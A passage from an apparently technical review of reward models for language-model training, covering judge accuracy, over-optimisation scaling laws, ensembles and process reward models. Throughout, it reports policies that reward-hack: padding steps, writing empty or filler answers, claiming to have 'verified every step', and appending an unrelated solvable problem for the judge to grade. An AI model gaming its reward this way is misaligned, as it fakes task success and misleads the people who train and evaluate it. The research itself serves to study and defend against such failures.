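Accuracy also counts every misranking equally. Shang and colleagues show that some errors are harmless and a few speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes A 2% of the time, C 30% and B 68%, and the rubric from the previous section gives them rewards of 1, 0.33 and 0. Training then raises the probability of C 3.6 times as fast as that of A, because the policy writes C much more often. As the policy writes C more often still, the rewards become more uniform and learning slows. If the judge wrongly gave C a reward of 0, training would make C less likely and A more likely from the start. In a simplified model of training, they prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough.

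In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the policy only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. In some cases partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so this isn't a general argument against rubrics.

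The theory led to a modified accuracy measure that doesn't count a misranking if the wrong response scores below the policy's average, since training will make that response less likely anyway. The new measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

### Judges that reason first

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared the accuracy of generative judges of creative writing with their value as teachers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the better one. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

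The researchers trained two kinds of judge at each size. The answer-only judge was trained by supervised fine-tuning to name the better story straight away. The thinking judge wrote out its reasoning first and was trained by GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict. Each judge then labelled pairs of new stories for online DPO. The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons.

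The thinking judges were more accurate on the test set at every size, but they usually produced worse policies. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at a gold rating of 961 Elo, and the one trained by the thinking judge peaked at 803. By step 460, the thinking judge's policy had fallen to 501, while its rating by its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. Its gold rating was then below the 542 reached with a thinking judge that had no training on the story pairs.

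A second tournament, with ratings on a different scale, compared all eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
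| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs.

More training could also make a judge a worse teacher. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Thinking judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed the largest. Larger policies peaked earlier with a thinking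 judge, at step 130 for 8 billion parameters compared with about step 320 for 4 billion.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse teacher, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases with the answer-only judges that people don't have. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the best stories from two settings, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The highly rated stories were also repetitive. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line. The study didn't test these trained judges on mathematics or code, where a written check may be more useful because it can find an actual error.

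### Responses the reward model hasn't seen

A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed test set, but the policy's responses change throughout training. They can drift away from the reward model's training examples, and training favours whatever the reward model overrates. This could explain much of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness for training. Raychev and colleagues consider it a plausible cause of their results, but they had no reliable measure of their judges' accuracy on stories the policies wrote later in training.

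Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, before reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on an existing dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. Part of this drop occurs because two samples from one model are often close in quality and hard to rank. Even a reward model trained entirely on the policy's own pairs ranked only 66.0% of them correctly, so unfamiliar responses account for perhaps 7 points of the 17.5-point drop.

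How much accuracy drops depends on the policy that generated the pairs. The public reward model RM-Tulu-V2-8B was right on 86.0% of the dataset's pairs, 75.1% of pairs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 70.5% of pairs from a fine-tuned Pythia-1B.

Scalar reward models are especially prone to the losses on new subjects and harder problems that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. Accuracy in one subject can also be a poor predictor of usefulness in another. In the best-of-N tests by Wen and colleagues, results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.24 with accuracy on code.

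Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on the policy's own responses. Switching to these responses lowered the test's correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised its correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65. However, the responses came from the policy before training, so the test couldn't detect the reward model's errors on responses the policy learned to write later.

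Training the reward model on the policy's responses has more support. Aggarwal and colleagues got better policies this way. Mixing pairs of these responses with the original data may be enough. When half of the prompts in the Pythia-2.8B experiment had pairs from the policy, accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 64.0%, and accuracy on the original dataset hardly changed, at 75.8%. Such a reward model can still go out of date as the policy changes, which is why DeepSeek kept adding newly labelled proofs to its proof grader's training data.

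## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

As a policy trains on a reward model's scores, the scores nearly always rise. Quality usually rises with them for a while, and may then fall. Over-optimisation is the regime in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward (the score used for training) but lowers the gold reward (the standard used to represent true quality in an experiment). This happened to the story-writing policy that Raychev and colleagues trained with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge.

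Reward hacking is a specific way to score high without doing the task, such as writing "Thought process:" and stopping. A few responses can contain a hack while average quality is still rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats padding, flattery and made-up reasoning as hacks that together widen the gap between proxy and true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The paper counts this as over-optimisation, but quality never fell, so under the stricter definition it is only reward hacking.

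A reward model overfits when it predicts its training pairs better than new pairs of the same kind. Because this is a fault of the reward model alone, a developer can measure it without training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But a policy can over-optimise a reward model that hasn't overfitted, because the policy may learn to write responses unlike any in the training or test pairs.

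Label noise in the data makes scoring errors more likely, but over-optimisation also occurs when every label agrees with the gold standard.

### How selection favours scoring errors

We can think of each score as quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of many responses probably has high quality, but its score probably also includes a large positive error.

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 8 responses is 2.0 points above average, of which 1.0 is quality and 1.0 is error. The best of 1,000 is 4.6 points above average, again split evenly. The score overstates the gain by a growing amount, but quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove that with errors like these, quality always rises with the score. Quality can fall with other kinds of error, for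 instance when the largest errors are concentrated in bad responses.

In the pen problem, suppose the policy writes solution A 20% of the time and solution B 79% of the time. In the remaining 1%, it writes B and adds that it has carefully verified every step. The reward model gives A a score of 1, plain B a score of 0 and the "verified" B a score of 2. This reward model is 98.75% accurate at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but best-of-N eventually ruins the results:

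| Samples (N) | Average score of the selected response | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 77% |
| 14 | 1.09 | 83% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 1.92 | 8% |

Drawing more samples mainly helps to find an A until there are 14, and after that it mainly finds the response that the reward model overrates.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

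Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold reward followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly scoring errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$.

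For best-of-N with illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the gain in quality peaks at 0.83 when $d=\alpha/2\beta=1.67$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.8, or about 43 samples. The gain falls to 0.66 with 1,000 samples and to zero with about 180,000 ($d=3.33$), while the proxy score rises throughout.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With the same two constants, the peak would be at $d=10.3$, a KL divergence of 106, but the fitted constants differ between the methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence both to optimise and to over-optimise, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much the two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike.

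The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

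The main limitation is that the gold standard is a model rather than a person. The experiment measures how the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but doesn't test whether those labels reflect what people want. If human labellers are themselves impressed by claims of careful checking, a policy could score well by this standard while getting worse.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising when quality peaks. The proxy score doesn't show when this happens, so the developer needs another measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements or problems with known answers.

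A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and using one doesn't require knowing where the gold reward peaks. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, though, it worked only as a kind of early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty ended the run earlier on the same curve. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

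Choosing too weak a penalty can be costly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare the optimal policy for a proxy reward with the optimal policy for the gold reward. Before rescaling, the proxy's error multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{\text{error}/\text{KL coefficient}}$$

If the proxy overrates a response by 0.5, this factor is 1.6 with a KL coefficient of 1 and 148 with a coefficient of 0.1. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO achieved much less reward than the theoretical maximum for a given KL divergence, while best-of-N came close to it. At the high end, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

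### How far more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

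Their proof uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant, so $pM$ is the effective number of comparisons for a prompt. They show that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ comes from bounding the gain from a small change of policy. A base policy that is independent of the rewards has an average gain of zero. Moving away from it by a KL divergence of $K$ gains at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t>0$, and minimising this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

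The limit from $M$ exists because the data cover few responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses to the prompt, so the policy can at best pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and here $n$ is about $2pM$.

The other half of the proof shows that a policy can get close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses uses up the $M$ comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. This stays within the KL budget, and for large budgets its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling.

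The data ceiling rises slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of effective comparisons. Going from a thousand effective comparisons to a million raises it from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$, a factor of about 1.4. Reaching the higher ceiling also requires nearly doubling the KL budget, from 7.6 to 14.5.

The formula describes a plateau rather than a fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Its average score equals the average gold reward under any policy that learns only from those comparisons, so over-optimisation can't happen. Real reward models, unlike this proxy, can give an extreme score to a kind of response they have no data on.

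To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then found each proxy's peak gold reward in best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

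The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. $\sqrt{\log M}$ and plain $\log M$ are harder to tell apart because their curves have almost the same shape over this range of $M$. For the smallest proxy, they explained 99.2% and 99.0%, and $\log M$ did slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Either way, each further gain takes many times more data. The researchers haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

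### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the KL constraint was weak, training often produced its best model after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

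Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy indicated which checkpoints were good.

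The cause partly differs from that in reinforcement learning. Because fixed pairs don't cover most possible responses, a policy can shift probability to responses outside the data without raising the DPO loss. A small network that Rafailov and colleagues trained on a single preference did this. Fresh samples should limit the problem, as they do with likelihood displacement.

### When a KL penalty can't help

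A KL penalty discourages unusual responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this fails if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, that is, if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The policy can then raise its average score with vastly overscored responses that are so rare that the KL divergence hardly changes.

For example, suppose the initial policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy writes responses scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. With $t=10$, the average score rises by 1.3 at a KL divergence of 0.37. With $t=1{,}000$, it rises by 1.5 at a KL divergence of only 0.013. In this second case, 99.9% of responses are unchanged, and the rest may be worthless if their high scores are all error. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding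 $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence would approach 1 as $t$ grows instead of falling toward 0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor:

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{a-1}\Big],\qquad a>1$$

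With $a=2$, the divergence in the example rises from 2.4 at $t=10$ to 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$, so the trick is no longer worthwhile. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, this penalty kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than the KL penalty did.

But heavy tails probably don't explain the usual fall in quality. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. An automated search found some high-scoring token sequences, but they were so improbable that using one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A better search might find worse cases.

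Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from a dependence between error and quality, as with the "verified" copies of solution B. The two can be dependent even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. If the errors are large only for mediocre responses, the highest scores go to mediocre responses, and strong enough selection brings quality back to average. Limiting the size of the reward rules out heavy tails but not this dependence, which caused the fall in the pen example even though no score was above 2.

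### Ensembles and pessimism

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an overrated response. Here are invented scores from five models:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| "Verified" B | 4.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The mean is still higher for B, because one model's mistake is large enough to outweigh the other models' scores. The last two rules are pessimistic, meaning they lower a response's reward when its quality is uncertain, and both score A higher.

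In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules in a setup like Gao's, using five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels reversed. The mean over-optimised with the reversed labels. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

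Under PPO without a KL penalty, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to remove it, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which limited the gains considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models.

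Neither kind of ensemble removed reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Policies still wrote overlong summaries when trained for summary quality, very short ones when trained for factual accuracy, and formulaic answers when trained to be helpful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, averaging removes the members' independent errors, but the policy converges on whatever bias they share. The two experiments' results differ, perhaps because Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues took most of theirs from people, whose biases every member can learn.

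Pessimistic rules also require scores that are comparable across reward models. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest zero. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

An ensemble of five also takes about five times the memory and compute of one model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a pessimistic rule for choosing among samples, which limits how strongly a high score can favour a response. Ordinary best-of-N got worse as the number of samples grew, but this rule did not.

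### Fresh labels

Labelling new responses from the optimised policy addresses shared errors more directly, if labellers can see those errors. In the pen example, the "verified" B makes up 1% of ordinary samples but 47% of those selected from 64, so a labeller who reads a few selected responses will soon find it.

Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If the developer trains a new reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, the gain becomes

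$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10.3$, three rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 6.5. This assumes that both constants stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together, which the researchers did not test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) did run repeated rounds, again with a gold model as the labeller. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, so the formula probably overestimates the gains at large $k$. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Restarting presumably discards behaviour the policy learned from earlier reward models.

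### From chat to reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from general instructions, conversations and summaries. Aouad and colleagues used a broad prompt set, in which 32.5% of the training prompts involved code and only 8.1% involved mathematics, but they report no separate results for either.

Quality does rise and then fall in mathematics. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues began to choose worse solutions beyond about 400 samples (a KL divergence of 5.0), while the much stronger process reward model of Lightman and colleagues was still extending its lead at 1,860 samples. This fits Gao's finding that better proxies over-optimise less. It also means that a safe number of samples for one reward model is a poor guide to the safe number for another.

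The formulas themselves should transfer less well. The theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes normally distributed quality with no upper limit, but a final answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy can't keep growing with $d$ once nearly every selected answer is right, and selection can't help on a problem the policy never solves. Errors are also likely to depend on quality, because a reward model that can't evaluate an argument has to score it mostly on style.

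Experiments on mathematics tasks directly support some remedies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward, on the theory that the reward is more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty and stopped the policy from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics tasks. It also helped when a program supplied the reward, by keeping the policy from focusing too much on format.

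Early stopping is also easier for reasoning tasks. A developer can measure accuracy on held-out problems with known answers during training and stop when it falls, without paying for new human judgements. But this check would miss a drift from sound solutions like A to ones like C, which reach the right answer by luck.

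## Reinforcement learning against step-level rewards

When the reward is an answer matcher, GRPO reinforces the false steps in solution C and gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. A process reward model could help with both problems. It can give a false step a low score even when the final answer is right, and it can score a wrong solution that fails on its last line differently from one that fails on its first.

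Developers have had more success using step-level reward models to choose among samples than to train policies. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that DeepSeek counted these models among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed R1. In their survey, Liu and colleagues suggest that step scores are noisier than outcome rewards, perhaps because there are too few step labels to train on.

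### What an outcome reward already contains

Outcome rewards may also contain more information about steps than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* considers solutions whose total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for their steps. A learner observes $n$ solutions and their totals. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to those totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in its estimate of a policy's expected reward is then at most a constant times

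$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The paper concludes that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$. Those factors can be large. To keep this bound the same, solutions with 50 steps need 1,000 times as many examples as solutions with 5.

The coverage assumption concerns $C$, the largest ratio, over all situations and possible next steps, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a given step to how often the policy that generated the data does. $C$ can be far smaller than the same ratio for whole solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely to make a particular choice at each of 10 unrelated steps, the ratio is 2 for any one step but 1,024 for the whole sequence.

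For a language model, however, the situation includes everything it has written so far. The ratio at the last step is therefore the ratio for the whole solution, and $C$ is 1,024 after all. This coverage problem leaves a weak guarantee for both step labels and outcomes, so it doesn't make step labels better. A network that recognises similar steps in different solutions may need much less data than the bound implies.

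The theorem also assumes that the total measures what the developer cares about. An answer matcher gives solution C a total of 1, so step rewards fitted to that total can't show that anything is wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the related point that, without step labels, the only evidence about whether a step is valid is its effect on the final result.

### High scores with almost no right answers

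The practical objection to step rewards is that policies learn to exploit them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Because this model estimates the chance of success at each step, the researchers used its last score. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy's accuracy never went above about 4%, or roughly one of the competition's 30 problems.

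In another run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because that model identifies the first wrong step. The policy reached the maximum reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, but its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error. The reward model does well on ProcessBench, but every solution there at least attempts the problem. Its score also depends little on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question from ordinary examples, the score fell by only 0.07 on average.

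The policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems were reworded, without changing the mathematics, to find out what it had learned from the Skywork model. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, they should remain after the rewording.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Little of this drop is probably a general effect of rewording, since rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 in a separate test with a larger Skywork model. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because elaborate but mistaken arguments could also keep their high scores after rewording, and accuracy on the training problems had barely moved.

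A direct attack gave different results about which reward models are weak. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the small Skywork model's scores on flawed solutions. Adding these tokens to eight other flawed solutions raised their average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same kind of search hardly affected Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and failed against Qwen's. Yet reinforcement learning defeated Qwen's model within 100 steps, so resistance to one form of optimisation does not reliably predict resistance to another.

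These runs were a hard test because the policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The reward also didn't check final answers. Rewarding only correct final answers would have taught the policy little too, because in nearly every group of sampled solutions, all would have been wrong and earned the same reward. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can exploit these reward models when nothing else constrains it, but it doesn't show what happens when a stronger policy trains on problems it can sometimes solve.

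### Padding, packing and saying nothing

Training also requires a rule for turning step scores into credit, and each simple rule rewards a different shortcut. Here are some invented scores for the pen problem:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B plus nine trivial true steps | 0.10, then 0.95 nine times | 8.65 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
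| An opening sentence only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the step rewards scores a padded wrong solution above a correct one. Averaging them also rewards padding, but less. Taking the minimum doesn't reward padding, but both the minimum and the average rank the empty opening above a complete, correct solution.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that policies learned several of these shortcuts. Their 14-billion-parameter reward model checks each step in writing, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version of the reward, 60% came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps judged correct. The policy began splitting simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later.

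Such padding can raise the reward very little. If one step is wrong and the verdict is "No", going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward from 0.379 to 0.390. But when every response in a group has the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns small differences like this into advantages as large as those from bigger differences in reward.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put its entire solution into a single step, which could earn the full reward. When there were no rules about format, policies attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that they could solve. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the assigned problems fell to nearly zero. Requiring a single final answer with nothing after it stopped this.

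*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared two 14-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same solutions. The supervised model learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The unsupervised model (uPRM) learned from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, so it needed neither human labels nor known answers. Both then supplied rewards under a rule close to the minimum.

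When trained with the supervised model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. Policies trained with that model ended up writing empty or almost empty responses, which scored about 0.65. With uPRM, the Qwen2.5-Math policies completed all 532 updates with no sign of reward hacking. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit uPRM after about 100 updates, but more mildly, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the pen problem, that step might be "To find the cost, we first work out how many groups of 3 there are."

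The source of the labels seems to explain the difference. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the supervised method but on uPRM's labels, the policy stopped producing empty responses and instead wrote full solutions as one long step.

Scoring the reasoning as a whole avoids the problem of adding up steps, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, call their reward a process reward, but it is a single grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 that a language model gives to the reasoning in a whole solution. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on this grade alone, its accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Its responses then kept getting longer, because the judge gave long ones higher grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the grade approached 1. By the end, the model was writing memorised filler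 unrelated to the question.

### Changing how the scores add up

Some remedies keep the step scores but change how credit is calculated from them. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) proposes two such changes after finding that policies earned reward by repeating unnecessary steps.

Clipping puts an upper limit on each step's reward. The limit must be zero or lower, or extra steps can still raise the total. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.8 from every score in the table above and replaces any positive result with 0. Solution B then gets −0.7 with or without its nine trivial steps, so padding doesn't increase its reward. Solution A and the opening sentence alone both get 0, so training needs some other reward to teach the policy to solve the problem rather than avoid it.

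Differencing replaces the scores with the differences between neighbouring steps. When training adds these up, everything in the middle cancels:

$$(p_1-p_2)+(p_2-p_3)+\dots+(p_{n-1}-p_n)=p_1-p_n$$

The total therefore stays within fixed limits no matter how many steps the policy writes. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports that both changes limited the total reward of artificially padded solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes them as defences against repetition and excessive length.

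Differences also have some theoretical support when the scores estimate a step's value. Subtracting the previous step's value from the current step's value gives the step's advantage, which is how much it raises the chance of success. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as optimal step rewards, whereas rewarding the values themselves can lead to a worse policy. But a step's advantage still can't identify the false first step in solution C.

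Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself for most of the reward hacking. Their method, PURE, makes a solution's value depend on its worst step. It first transforms each score $r_i$:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is close to 0, the lowest score stays as it is and every other score becomes almost 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then gives each step the sum of the transformed scores from that point on. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. Here is solution C with a planning step in front, again with invented scores:

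| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
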